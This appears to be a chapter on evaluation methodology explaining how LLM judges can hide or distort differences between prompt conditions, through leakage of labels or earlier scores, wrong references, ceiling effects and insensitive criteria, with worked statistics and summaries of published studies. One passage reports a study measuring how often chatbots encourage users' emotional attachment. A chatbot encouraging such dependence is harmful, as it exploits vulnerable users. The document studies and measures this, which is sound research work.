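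The decoding settings must match as well, including the temperature, any rule that excludes unlikely tokens, the maximum answer length and, for models that reason before replying, the amount of reasoning. DeepSWE-preview's 11-point difference between temperatures shows how easily a mismatch could cancel a real effect. A match is not always possible when the conditions are two different models. *M-GATE* (2026) notes, for example, that some reasoning models do not accept temperature zero. The alternative is to run each model at its default setting, take several samples, and report that the settings differ. The hardware must also match. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the number and version of GPUs can change a model's responses.

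Comparing two prompts requires one more control, because any added sentence changes the probabilities, whatever it means. If 30 verdicts differ between the team's conditions and 13 differ in the repeat, the extra 17 could come from the cautionary content or just from the added text. To tell which, the team can add a third condition that rewords the original prompt without changing its meaning and makes it about as long as the prompt with the instruction. If the rewording also changes about 30 verdicts, the team has no evidence that the cautionary content matters.

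Rewording the instruction also helps check a null result. A particular phrasing might lower the quality of the answers through its content and raise it by making the format clearer, and the two effects could cancel out. The team can test three or four phrasings and see whether all of them give a difference near zero. Someone should first check that the phrasings mean the same thing, since changing "mention risks" to "mention serious risks" changes the instruction.

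### Comparing whole distributions of answers

A pass rate records only whether each answer passes or fails. Suppose half of the answers to a question about dosage pass, both with and without the instruction. The failing answers give the wrong dose without the instruction but decline to answer with it. The pass rate doesn't show this difference, which could matter a great deal to a patient.

*Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) introduces distribution-based perturbation analysis, a test that can detect such changes. For one question, researchers draw k answers to the original prompt and k to the changed prompt. A separate model turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the angle between two embeddings measures how similar the answers are. Researchers then compare two sets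 of similarities. The first comes from pairs of answers to the original prompt and shows how much answers vary when the prompt stays the same. The second comes from pairs with one answer from each prompt. The effect size is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two sets, which measures how far apart their distributions are.

The divergence is rarely exactly zero in a finite sample, so the researchers need to know what size to expect by chance. They mix all 2k answers, split them at random into two groups of k, and calculate the divergence again. After B such shuffles, the p-value is

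p = (1 + c) / (1 + B)

where c is the number of shuffles with a divergence at least as large as the observed one. The procedure shuffles the answers and not the similarities, because each answer contributes to many similarities and these are not independent.

In one experiment, Rauba and colleagues told models to act in a certain role and then asked them a healthcare question. GPT-4's answers did not shift significantly for any of four medical roles. Acting as a doctor gave a divergence of 0.22, which chance could explain, while acting as a comedian gave a significant divergence of 0.32. Results for smaller models were less orderly. Gemma-2-9B's answers shifted significantly for three of the medical roles but for none of the other four, which included a child and a robot from the future. A pass rate might show no difference where this test finds one, because a model acting as a comedian and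 one acting as a doctor could both give advice that meets the pass mark. The experiment had no pass mark, so it does not measure how often that happens.

If the team ran a separate test on each of the 200 items, about ten would come out significant by chance at a threshold of 0.05. The simplest correction, which Rauba and colleagues describe, divides the threshold by the number of tests, giving 0.00025. With B shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(1 + B), so the team would need at least 3,999 shuffles per item. It would also need more than five answers per condition, because ten answers can be split into two groups of five in only 252 ways.

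Rauba and colleagues also altered patient details in prompts about the risk of heart disease. Some details, such as the patient's name, should not affect the recommendation, while others, such as cholesterol, could. Counting how often the test flags each kind of change shows whether a model responds to the content of the prompt or to any edit at all. The rewording control follows the same reasoning, but here the researchers also know which answers ought to change.

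A significant shift still does not establish a change in the behavior the team cares about. The instruction to mention risks will almost certainly shift the meaning of the answers, so this test would be little more than another manipulation check. The test can also miss an important change. An answer that recommends 50 milligrams may have nearly the same embedding as one that recommends 5, although the difference could be fatal. Rauba and colleagues therefore interpret a non-significant result as no detectable shift under the chosen measure of similarity. The same limit applies to token probabilities, since the model may only have become more likely to write "recommend" where it used to write "suggest". The team still has to score the quality of the answers to find out whether they got worse.

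## Did the judge see information that fixed its scores?

A judge's prompt usually contains more than the answer being scored. The team's script might paste in the whole conversation, including the instruction to mention risks and admit uncertainty. A judge that sees this instruction may not mark down a vague answer, because the vagueness follows from the instruction. The score then depends on the instruction as well as the quality of the answer.

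Judge leakage occurs when information other than the answer's quality reaches the judge and influences its score. That information could be the condition's label, the text of the treatment, the name of the model, a score from an earlier round, other models' answers, or a reference answer that is wrong or too narrow. Material the judge needs to assess the answer, such as the source document for a summary, is not in itself leakage. The term has no settled use, and researchers have studied the same problem under names such as anchoring bias, peer context and hidden shortcuts.

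Preference leakage sounds similar but begins earlier, when developers train the model. Li, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Leakage*, define it as the inflated score a judge gives to a model trained on data from the judge itself or a related model. They had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answer 30,000 prompts, trained small "student" models on each set of answers, then had the same three large models judge the students against one another. For each pair of judges, they compared a judge's win rate for its own student with the average of both judges' win rates for that student. If GPT-4o gave its student a win rate of 60% and Gemini gave the same student 40%, GPT-4o's figure would be 20% above the average of 50%. For students based on Qwen-2.5-14B, the mean excess was 27.9% with GPT-4o and Gemini as the judges, but 1.7% with GPT-4o and Llama.

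Preference leakage can hide a difference if the weaker of two models was trained on outputs from a model related to the judge. Removing the models' names from the judge's prompt will not help, because the judge responds to style, format and wording. The team would need a judge unrelated to either model, which is hard to guarantee because most developers do not disclose their training data.

### How a cue hides an effect

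A simple model shows what leakage can do to a comparison:

score = a × quality + b × cue

Quality is what a perfect judge would give the answer, in points. The cue is 1 if the judge sees the extra information and 0 if it does not. The number a is how far the score moves when quality changes by one point, and b is how many points the cue adds or removes. A perfect judge would have a = 1 and b = 0. Subtracting one condition from the other gives

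difference in score = a × (difference in quality) + b × (difference in cue)

Suppose the instruction improves the answers by 0.4 points and a is 0.5, so the improvement adds 0.2 to the scores. But the label "cautious" on these answers lowers the judge's scores by 0.2, perhaps because the judge associates caution with evasiveness. The measured difference is then zero. Conversely, a label that sounds responsible could raise the scores and hide a loss of quality. If the instruction had not changed the quality, the label "cautious" alone would have created a difference of −0.2.

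If the judge sees the same cue in both conditions, it may rely on the cue instead of the answer and miss real differences. For example, a script might show the judge an earlier score for each question and use the same number in both conditions. If the judge copies that number, the two scores will match however much the answers differ. Even if the judge's scores reflect 5% of the real difference, a loss of 0.4 points will appear as a loss of 0.02. A cue that only adds the same amount to every score doesn't affect the average difference, because that amount cancels in the subtraction.

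Copying could explain why the team's verdicts matched on all 200 items. Cancellation is much less likely, because the instruction would help some answers more than others, so some verdicts would differ between the conditions even if the average did not.

### Earlier scores

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) tested how seeing an earlier score affects a judge. Eight models scored 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with a pass mark of 4. In one condition the judge saw only the task, the text and the scoring guide. In another it also saw a note that the text was a revision, the attempt number and an earlier score. The researchers drew that score at random between 0 and 3.99, so it carried no information about the text. They ran each combination of judge, text, prompt and temperature 100 times.

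Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores when they saw this note. The average score fell by 0.71 points for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 0.41 for GPT-4.1, but by only 0.01 for Llama 3.1 8B, which chance could explain. The share of scores at or above the pass mark fell by 22 percentage points for Claude and 14 for GPT-4.1. Scores fell by an average of 0.34 points for factual answers and 0.05 for code reviews. In selected judges examined more closely, adding the note affected scores much more than changing the number in it. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor a warning to disregard the note reduced the overall effect on scores.

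The texts stayed the same, so this part of the study shows a shifted score, not a hidden effect, but such a shift could easily hide an effect in practice. Suppose a company has GPT-4.1 score first drafts without a note and revised drafts with the earlier score attached. If the shift is the same as in the experiment, a revision that deserves 0.4 points more than the draft will get about the same score. Attaching the note to both versions can still hide a difference in pass rates. For example, a score of 4.5 passes and 3.8 fails, but if the note lowers both by 0.7, both answers fail.

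Kapetanovic and colleagues also tested classification decisions on industry data with human labels. The notes blocked 48% of error corrections and moved about 10% of correct judgments toward an assigned wrong label. This is closer to what could hide a real difference between conditions, because a judge that repeats an earlier wrong verdict may give an improved answer the same verdict as the one it replaced.

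### Other agents' answers

When several models discuss a question before one of them gives a final answer, the judge may see the discussion along with the answer. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) separated the discussion's effect on the answer from its effect on the judge. Four models answered 500 questions from each of three benchmarks, read six responses attributed to named people, and answered again. The six responses were all correct, all wrong, or evenly split. Judges then scored each final answer twice on a scale of 1 to 5, once with the six responses visible and once without.

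The responses the model saw changed its answers. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of common misconceptions, a separate classifier measured how strongly each answer supported a particular wrong claim. The average was 14.2% when the model had seen no responses, 9.0% after six correct ones and 32.6% after six wrong ones.

The responses shown to the judges also changed their scores for identical answers, and the direction depended on the judge. On the same benchmark, Mistral-7B gave higher scores when shown six correct responses and lower scores when shown six wrong ones, which exaggerated the effect of the responses on the answers. GPT-4o, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B did the reverse. They scored an answer higher when it appeared next to six wrong responses, which made the damage from those responses look smaller. Qwen2.5-7B's scores hardly changed on this benchmark.

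This experiment shows more than a shifted score, because some judges understated a real effect on the answers. The measured effect shrank but did not disappear. The experiment also shows a risk in averaging over judges. If one judge exaggerates an effect and another understates it by the same amount, their average reaction to the cue will be zero, and a leakage check that uses only this average will miss both errors. Guerra and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results for each judge.

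### Wrong reference answers

Many evaluations give the judge a reference answer, usually the same one in both conditions. If the reference is wrong, the harm depends on how the judge uses it. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats*, Yeadon, Hardy and colleagues (2026) had five models mark answers to 1,151 physics questions from school exams and university textbooks. The models marked each answer without a reference solution, with the correct one, and with a false one. The researchers had DeepSeek-V3.2, one of the five models, make the false solutions by altering the correct ones, for example by flipping a sign or changing a number by a factor of ten.

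The researchers averaged the five models' marks and measured how far this average was from the human marks, as a share of the marks available. The average error was 0.127 without a solution, 0.083 with the correct solution and 0.316 with the false one. Many correct answers received almost no marks because they differed from the false solution. The rank correlation with human marks, which is 1 when two markers put the answers in the same order, fell from 0.849 without a solution to 0.772 with a false one. The judges could still rank answers fairly well, so the false solution mainly shifted their scores.

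Each question in that ranking had only one answer, so the ranking compared answers to different questions. An evaluation with two conditions compares two answers to the same question. If the reference for that question is wrong, a correct answer and an incorrect one may both differ from it and fail, which would hide the difference between them. The physics experiment could not measure how often this happens.

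The question-answering study *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing it. The researchers replaced correct references with wrong ones and gave 13 judges two answers to each question, one that matched the original reference and one that matched the replacement. The judges were supposed to accept whichever answer agreed with the reference they were given. With random replacements on the SciQ science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. Across the judges, accuracy fell especially sharply when the answer matched the replacement, so judges often rejected an answer that agreed with the reference they were given.

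A judge that rejected both answers to every question would score exactly 50%. GPT-4o's overall accuracy does not prove that it did this, but rejecting both answers would fit the pattern of errors. When a judge rejects both, two answers that should get different verdicts get the same one. Of the experiments described here, this comes closest to a hidden effect. The cause is unusual, because these judges ignored the reference in favor of what they already believed. When Lee and colleagues chose replacements that agreed with the judge's beliefs, the drop in accuracy almost disappeared.

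The physics judges followed false solutions, while many of the question-answering judges ignored false references. Plausibility may explain part of this difference. A random replacement could answer a question about goalkeepers with the name of someone who never played football, while an altered physics solution still looked like a physics solution. With plausible replacements, GPT-4o's accuracy on SciQ fell only to 77.1%. The studies also used different judges. GPT-5 lost at most 2.8 points under any replacement in the main results, and the physics study used models of GPT-5's generation or newer. If recent judges follow references more faithfully, errors in the references will distort their scores more.

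Reference material can also make scores more alike even when it is correct. In another part of the physics study, the judges marked essays out of 100. When the researchers added sample essays with their marks, the standard deviation of the judges' marks fell from 11.0 to 4.3, compared with 6.1 for human markers. The judges' average mark moved to within about two marks of the human average, but their ranking of the essays still had almost no relation to the human ranking. An evaluation with such a judge could miss a difference between good and bad essays. We can't tell from this study whether it would, because the human markers barely agreed with one another either (average rank correlation 0.054).

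### Changing the cue and keeping the answer

Before running new tests, the team should check the prompts its judge received. A script can replace the answer in each prompt with a placeholder and compare the two conditions. For each item, the two prompts should then be identical. A difference could be as small as a filename that contains the word "cautious". The script should also search the prompts for earlier scores and model names, because the comparison will miss any cue that is the same in both conditions.

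If the team finds a cue, it can measure the cue's effect with a cue-swap test, which keeps the answer fixed and changes the cue. For a condition label, the judge scores each answer once with the label "standard" and once with the label "cautious". The average difference between the two scores is the effect of the label, or b in the model above. The team should test both sets of answers, because a judge may react to a label only when it seems to fit the answer. It should also have the judge score some answers twice with the same label, to show how much the scores vary by chance.

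If the judge saw an earlier score that was the same in both conditions, the team can set that score to 2 in one run and 5 in another. If the judge's own scores rise by almost three points, the judge is mostly copying the earlier score.

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) ran cue-swap tests on six judges. Each judge chose the better of two answers to each of 100 factual questions, and the better of two texts for each of 100 creative writing prompts. The researchers labeled one answer as dating from 1950 and the other from 2025, then swapped the labels. On the factual questions, GPT-4o chose a given answer 30 percentage points more often when it had the newer date. On creative writing, Claude 3 Haiku chose a given text 71 points more often when it had the newer date. Because the answers themselves stayed the same, the test shows that the labels shifted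 the verdicts. It doesn't measure how often a label would hide a difference in quality, but a judge that changes its choice this readily with the date could not measure a small difference.

In these two cases, the reasons the judges gave for their choices never mentioned the dates. Two other judges mentioned the dates in about half of their reasons on the factual questions, and their choices still shifted by more than 30 points. Reading a judge's reasons is therefore not an adequate check for leakage.

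After a cue-swap test, the team should rescore all 400 answers blind and compare the new estimate of the instruction's effect with the old one. This requires another round of judging but no new answers. The table continues the earlier example, in which the instruction improves the answers by 0.4 points.

| | Label visible | Blind |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with the instruction | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| Average score without it | 4.0 | 4.0 |
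| Estimated effect of the instruction | 0 | +0.2 |

To check whether chance could explain the gap between the two estimates, the team calculates for each item

g = (paired difference with the label visible) − (paired difference when blind)

and finds the mean and standard error of g. Here the mean is −0.2. If g has a standard deviation of 0.8 over 200 items, its standard error is 0.8/√200 = 0.057, and the 95% interval runs from −0.31 to −0.09. The label therefore changed the result. It would be a mistake to skip this step and note only that one estimate is significant and the other is not, because two estimates can fall on opposite sides of the threshold while barely differing from each other.

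The blind estimate is still only half of the true improvement, because blinding removes the effect of the label but the judge's score moves by half a point for each point of quality. If the blind estimate were also zero, the team could rule out the label as the explanation, but not the judge's insensitivity to quality.

*SGHA* (2026), which compares methods for finding research problems, is an example of blind scoring. The researchers finalized all the outputs before any judge saw them. Five judges from different providers then scored them in the same format without method labels, and the researchers used the key linking outputs to methods only after scoring. The team could do the same with random identifiers, and should mix the two conditions so that the order doesn't reveal which is which.

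The answers may still reveal the condition. For example, a judge can recognize a cautious answer by its warnings, even without a label. The team can measure this by asking another model to guess which condition each answer came from. A success rate of about 50% means the blinding worked, while 90% means the judge could probably have guessed too. Deleting the warnings would not solve the problem, because they may affect the quality of the answer. The team should report the success rate along with the blind estimate.

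It also matters which information a blind rescore removes. In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) had nine models describe short animations of two triangles. In some clips the triangles moved at random, in others one chased or followed the other, and in the rest one tricked or persuaded the other. Three judges scored from 0 to 5 how much intention each description attributed to the triangles. The judges' prompts gave the type of clip, its plot, and an expected score based on the average for human participants. In an audit, the researchers realized that the expected score could pull the judges toward the same human averages the models were being compared with.

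They had the judges score the same descriptions again without the expected score. For the clips about tricking and persuading, the average fell from 2.46 to 2.31 with the main version of the images. The median for each type of clip stayed the same, and so did the conclusion that the models attributed too little intention. Seeing the expected score therefore shifted the scores slightly but did not hide an effect. The judges still knew the type of clip, so the comparison doesn't measure the effect of that label. There was a reason to keep the label, since the judges also had to score whether each description fitted the plot, and the human raters in the original psychology study had the same information.

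### When the judge needs more than the answer

The most serious objection to blind scoring is that a judge with too little information makes mistakes. Guerra and colleagues had judges score answers that the researchers already knew to be right or wrong. Judges who couldn't see the correct answer gave the right answers an average of 3.91 and the wrong ones 2.32, a gap of 1.59 points. The gap grew to 3.30 when the judges could see it. Part of that increase was easy to get, because the right answers were the benchmark's own and a judge could match the text. But the physics judges also made smaller errors when they had the correct solution.

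Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, found a similar benefit from source documents. On a benchmark that tests whether claims follow from a source, three judges had a balanced accuracy between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of faulty items a judge flags and the share of sound items it does not flag, and guessing gives 0.5. Judges that miss errors because they lack the source are a separate cause of null results. *LLM-as-a-Judge for Contest-Style Human-AI Co-Creation* (2026) reports that judges of programming attempts improved once they received the full problem statement instead of only its identifier.

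These results are a good reason to give the judge the question and the source, but not the condition label. The team can include a piece of information if it would be the same whichever condition produced the answer, and if a competent human marker would need it. The question, the source document and a verified solution pass both tests. An earlier score may pass the first test if it is the same in both conditions, but like a label or a model's name, it does not help anyone mark the answer.

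Even a correct reference can distort the judge's scores when a question has many good answers. Kumar and colleagues found that giving a judge of news summaries the original article raised its precision, the share of its complaints that point to a real error. Adding a correct reference summary alongside the article removed 82% of that gain. A reference can also favor one condition. If the team's reference answers contain no warnings, the judge may mark down a cautious answer for including them, even though the reference is correct and identical in both conditions. To check for this, the team can score all the answers with and without the reference and compare the two estimates of the instruction's effect.

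Other agents' answers are harder to classify, because a discussion may contain evidence the judge needs. Guerra and colleagues suggest having the judge score the answer blind first, then report whether the discussion changes its score. In the contest study, the value of extra context depended on the judge. Three judges improved without information about the participants, but Claude's improvement was clearly above zero only when it also had that information.

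Sometimes the treatment text defines what counts as a good answer. To score whether the model followed an instruction to mention risks, for example, the judge needs to see that instruction. It can apply the same criterion to all 400 answers, including those written without the instruction, and still not be told which condition each answer came from. Answer quality needs a separate score, and the judge should not see the instruction at all when giving it.

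## Could the scoring have registered the difference?

Scoring may still hide a loss of quality when the judge sees the question and the answer but nothing that reveals the condition. Suppose 120 of the team's 200 answers score 5 without the instruction and 80 score 4, for an average of 4.6. With the instruction, 40 score 5 and 160 score 4, for an average of 4.2. Every answer passes in both conditions because it scores at least 4, so all 200 verdicts match despite the lower average.

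The loss appears in the judge's raw scores but not in the pass rate. If 80 answers fell from 5 to 4 and the other 120 kept their scores, the average paired difference is −0.4 with a standard error of 0.035, more than 11 standard errors below zero. The team can find the loss by comparing the raw scores it already has, and should do so before paying for any new test.

### Room on the scale

A ceiling effect occurs when scores are too close to the top of the scale to rise much, and a floor effect is the same problem at the bottom. If 95% of answers already pass, no instruction can raise the pass rate by more than five percentage points. Trials with people have a floor effect when few participants in any group finish the task, as in a laboratory trial described later.

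A pass mark further limits the differences the scoring can register, because the pass rate changes only when answers cross the mark. Suppose answer quality follows a bell curve and the instruction lowers every answer by a fifth of a standard deviation. If the average answer starts at the pass mark, the pass rate falls from 50% to 42%. If it starts two standard deviations above the mark, the pass rate falls from 97.7% to 96.4%, which is two or three answers in 200.

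Coarse scales can hide changes too. If a judge rounds to whole numbers, a fall in quality from 4.4 to 3.6 leaves the score at 4, while a fall from 3.6 to 3.4 lowers it to 3. These rounding errors roughly cancel when the answers vary widely in quality, but not when they are much alike, for instance if most are worth about 4.2 and the instruction lowers them to 3.8. A finer scale helps if the judge uses the extra values. If it doesn't, the team can show the judge both answers to a question and ask which is better, since two answers that each deserve a 4 may still differ in quality.

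When nearly all the scores are high, the answers may all be good, or the judge may give high scores to everything. Mehrabi, Aliannejadi and Siro (2026), in *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge*, found a way to tell which. They compared nine ways of prompting a judge, using four judges and 27 languages, most of them African. To keep quality constant, they mainly had the judges score human-written reference texts. Average scores for question answering and for reference translations were above 4.5 out of 5, which left little room for one prompt to produce higher scores than another.

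Three of the judges then scored translations and summaries written by AI systems. Their average scores fell from 4.3–4.4 to 3.3–3.7, and the standard deviations rose from 0.6–0.7 to 1.0–1.4. The judges used the lower part of the scale when the texts were worse, so their scores for the references bunched together largely because of a ceiling effect. But a wider spread doesn't prove that the low scores went to the right texts. On system translations into African languages, the judges' scores had a rank correlation of only 0.22 to 0.46 with human ratings.

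A ceiling can also make good judges look unreliable. If two judges each give 95% of answers a 5, they will agree on at least 90% of answers even if their choices are unrelated. Statistics that subtract chance agreement then have almost nothing left to measure. Mehrabi and colleagues found that one such statistic, Fleiss' kappa, fell toward zero on the reference texts even though the judges' raw agreement was substantial.

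### Too hard, then too easy

Making a test easier or harder can move scores from one end of the scale to the other. *Testing whether language model harnesses transfer the wrong strategy* (Hurley, 2026) describes this happening at Braintrust, a company that sells evaluation software. Hurley was testing an adapter that trains a model to split a long text into chunks, work on each chunk, and combine the results. The concern was that the adapter would make the model add up the results even when adding is wrong.

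The test used two tasks on the same emails. In one, the model counted emails with certain features, so adding the chunk totals gave the right answer. In the other, it counted distinct senders, so adding the totals would count a sender twice if they appeared in two chunks. Hurley predicted that the adapter would reduce accuracy more on the sender task than on the email task. The last column of the table gives the change in accuracy on the sender task minus the change on the email task, so a negative number fits the prediction.

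| Version | Email task, without → with adapter | Sender task, without → with adapter | Difference between the changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt, 8 pairs of tasks | 12.5% → 0% | 25% → 0% | −12.5 points |
| Redesign, 8 pairs used for development | 62.5% → 62.5% | 75% → 75% | 0 |
| Redesign, 5 new pairs | 60% → 80% | 100% → 100% | −20 points |

The first attempt was too hard because a single email question could require several hundred small decisions and an exact total at the end. If a model gets each of 300 decisions right 99% of the time and any error spoils the total, it will answer only about 5% of such questions correctly. With the adapter, the model answered no questions correctly on either task. The sender score fell further only because it had started higher, and the 12.5-point difference was one question, since each task had eight.

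Hurley then made the reading easier by stating each email's sender and features directly. On the new pairs, the sender task became too easy. Accuracy could have fallen from 100%, but the model never counted anyone twice, with or without the adapter. The −20-point difference came from one extra correct answer on the email task. In both failed versions, scores at the top or bottom of the scale had produced a difference that matched the prediction.

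A rule set in advance required every accuracy figure to lie between 10% and 90%. Both times, a figure fell outside that range, so Hurley stopped the test and did not report the result as support. The question remains open, partly because Hurley never confirmed that the adapter led the model to treat the two tasks as similar.

The team could adopt the same rule after a small pilot without the instruction. If 98% of the pilot answers pass, the team needs harder questions or a higher pass mark. It should then collect new answers in both conditions. If it instead picked questions the model failed in the pilot and reused those failures as its baseline, the condition with the instruction would look better simply because some of the failures were bad luck.

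### A judge that avoids part of the scale

Even when the answers vary, a judge may use only part of the scale. *CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) measured whether chatbots encourage users who become emotionally attached to them. A language model played the user in 800 conversations with eight chatbots. In the control conversations, the user showed no growing attachment. In the others, the user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, expressed affection for it, depended on it, or did all three. Two judges scored each reply from 0 to 3 on seven signs of encouragement, where 0 meant setting a boundary, 1 meant a neutral reply, and 3 meant active encouragement.

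The main judge, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 52.4% of replies as 0, while the second judge, GPT-5.2, scored only 8.9% as 0. As a result, the average score in the control conversations was 0.289 with the main judge and 1.207 with the second. When the user did all three things at once, scores rose significantly for six of the eight chatbots with the main judge, but for only four with the second.

Suppose one judge scores four control replies 0, 0, 0 and 1 and four replies under pressure 1, 1, 1 and 2. The average rises by 1 point under pressure. If another judge gives a 1 wherever the first gave a 0, the control replies all score 1, the scores under pressure stay the same, and the average rises by only 0.25. The second judge never ranks a worse reply above a better one, so the two judges will look similar if only their rankings are compared.

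Singh and colleagues found that the judges' overall scores had a rank correlation of 0.80 across all the conversations, yet the judges led to different conclusions in 10 of 24 tests of a single kind of pressure. The correlation was high largely because the chatbots differed so much from one another. Each test compares conversations with the same chatbot, and among those the correlation averaged 0.47.

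The problem probably came from a rule in the scoring guide that gave ordinary sympathy toward a distressed user a 1 instead of a 0. The researchers wrote this rule for the three signs related to dependence, but GPT-5.2 seems to have applied it to all seven. Agreement between judges does not show which one used the scale correctly, and the main judge was also the model that had played the users. But anyone using only GPT-5.2 would have reported no significant effect for four chatbots. Counting how often a judge gives each score in the control condition takes minutes and would have revealed the unused zeros.

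### Criteria that leave out what changed

An evaluation can't register a difference if its scoring gives no weight to the quality that changed, even if the scale has plenty of room. The most thorough demonstration is *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (Kim, Zouhar and colleagues, 2026), which tested a standard method called Error Span Annotation. An annotator sees a whole translated document, marks the errors in each segment (a sentence or paragraph), labels each error major or minor, and gives the segment a score from 0 to 100. The document's score is the average of its segment scores. People who use the method assume that annotators will take the document's coherence into account because they can see all of it.

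To test this assumption, the researchers used English texts that nine translation systems and a human had translated into Korean. In the coherent condition, every segment of a document came from the same translator. In the mixed condition, the segments stayed in their original order but came from different translators. The verb at the end of a Korean sentence shows the speaker's level of formality, so the mixing was easy to notice. One document switched from plain to formal to informal speech within three sentences. A third condition showed each segment alone.

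Ten professional translators, who did not know about the mixing, made 18,420 annotations. The average score was 86.1 for coherent documents, 86.9 for mixed ones and 85.6 for segments shown alone. Across 308 matched pairs of scores, the coherent version scored 1.0 point lower than the mixed one (90% confidence interval −2.05 to +0.04). An equivalence test placed the difference within three points, a margin the researchers had chosen in advance as too small to matter.

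The error marks did not reveal the mixing either. Annotators marked an average of 2.31 errors per segment in coherent documents and 2.37 in mixed ones. If they had marked the sudden changes of style, the errors in mixed documents should have clustered near the boundaries between segments. But in both conditions, half the errors lay in the first or last fifth of a segment. The translators' ranking by score was also similar in both conditions, with a correlation of 0.78. That finding is less secure, because its confidence interval extended down to 0.54, below the researchers' minimum of 0.667.

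The researchers also tried 14 automatic metrics, and all gave equivalent scores to coherent and mixed documents. Six of them score segments one at a time, so they could not respond to the mixing. The other eight use the whole document or the surrounding text, so their failure is more informative.

These results could have meant that the mixed documents read well. To find out, the researchers showed three other readers 102 pairs of passages. Both passages in a pair contained the same six segments, but one came from a single translator and the other was mixed. The two versions of each segment were about equal in quality. The readers did not know how the passages had been made. They were asked which passage read like the work of one consistent translator, and they chose the single-translator passage in 89 pairs (87.3%).

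The mixing had therefore damaged the documents in a way readers could see, but the scores didn't reflect it. Kim and colleagues conclude that the protocol was at fault. Incoherence is a property of the whole document, but the annotators had to record everything segment by segment. When three sentences are each correct but don't fit together, it isn't obvious which one should lose points. The annotators did know that coherence mattered, because their guidelines told them to lower a segment's score for inconsistent terms or formality and for poor logical flow, and gave examples.

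The three readers were researchers, not the ten translators, and the question drew their attention to consistency. The check therefore shows that people could see the incoherence when they looked for it, but not that the translators noticed it while marking errors. Scores for segments shown alone explained 52% of the variance in scores for mixed documents but only 20% for coherent ones. This is indirect evidence that the translators seem to have made some use of the context when it was coherent. Asking the same translators to rate coherence separately would have tested this directly, but the researchers left that question out to test the method as people use it. With a different protocol, they could have asked whether the translators overlooked the incoherence or had no good place to record it. The study covers one language pair and one scoring method.

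The team can run a similar check on its own null result. If its judge scores mainly for accuracy, an answer buried under warnings may score the same as a direct one. The team could show readers unlabeled pairs of answers, one written with the instruction and one without, and ask which answers the question more directly. If readers choose the one written without the instruction nearly every time while the scores match, the scoring needs a separate criterion for directness. Because the team would have chosen that criterion after seeing these answers, it should test the criterion on new questions.

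### Does the judge respond to relevant changes?

A judge can have the right criterion and still apply it poorly. Most tests of judges check whether a verdict stays the same after an irrelevant change, such as new formatting, but a judge that passes every answer would score perfectly. A complete test also checks whether the verdict changes after a relevant edit. Both checks are necessary, because a judge that changes its verdict after every edit would score perfectly on the second alone.

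In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran both halves on seven judges that had to decide whether a claim went beyond its evidence. A language model made small edits to each claim. Some changed only the format, style or order of clauses. Others widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more confident by removing a word such as "may". Three people who did not know which version was edited decided whether the edit made the claim stronger. The researchers kept an edit only if at least two of the three agreed that it had the intended effect.

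The judges' verdicts stayed the same for 94.5% of the irrelevant edits but changed for only 31.9% of the relevant ones. A consistency test alone would have made these judges look excellent. They were especially likely to miss changes in confidence. Removing a hedge changed 21.0% of verdicts, while strengthening a quantifier, such as changing "some" to "all", changed 44.5%. This matters for the team because its instruction tells the model to admit uncertainty. A judge that often misses the removal of a hedge may also miss an unnecessary hedge, although the study did not test that.

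The figure for relevant edits may exaggerate the team's problem, because these edits changed a few words of one claim, while the instruction can change a whole answer. Chen and colleagues also obtained each verdict by applying a cutoff to a graded score, so some edits could have moved the score without changing the verdict. The figure for irrelevant edits may be too favorable, because it leaves out edits that only made the text longer, and other research has found that length influences judges. The researchers excluded them because their annotators disagreed about whether the added length changed the claim.

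A judge may also miss a relevant change because it lacks the document that would reveal it. Kumar and colleagues, at the company Hosho, give an example from a system that looks up passages and answers questions from them. Someone asked what a second-story addition typically costs, and the system replied that the three passages it had found did not settle the question, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. A judge that saw only the reply found no error in three separate runs. When the same judge also saw the passages, it identified the error.

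The team's instruction could easily cause this kind of error. A model told to admit uncertainty may answer "I don't know" when the information is plainly in its source, and a judge without the source will take that answer as careful. These errors could make the answers in one condition worse without changing the scores.

A stronger judge does not make up for a missing source. On a set of answers in which people had marked the errors, the most capable judge in the study had an F1 score of 0.217 without the source, while a mid-priced judge with the source scored 0.336. F1 combines the share of real errors the judge found with the share of its reported errors that were real. Its maximum is 1, so both judges did badly. The judge does not need the whole source. It kept 98% of its ability to find errors when given only the most relevant 11%, but placing the source among ten irrelevant documents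 reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 points.

### How judge errors shrink a difference

Judges that make mistakes usually make a real difference look smaller, and two numbers determine by how much. Sensitivity is the probability that the judge passes an answer that deserves to pass. Specificity is the probability that it fails an answer that deserves to fail. If p is the share of answers that deserve to pass, then

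observed pass rate = sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)

The first term counts the good answers that the judge passes, and the second counts the bad answers that it passes by mistake. Collecting the terms that contain p gives

observed pass rate = (1 − specificity) + (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × p

If the judge is equally accurate in both conditions, the part without p is the same in both and disappears when the team subtracts one pass rate from the other:

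observed difference = (sensitivity + specificity − 1) × true difference

With a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.75, the multiplier is 0.60. If 80% of answers deserve to pass without the instruction and 70% with it, the judge will pass 73% and 67% on average, so a true gap of 10 points appears as 6. A judge that decides by tossing a coin has a multiplier of zero and would hide any difference.

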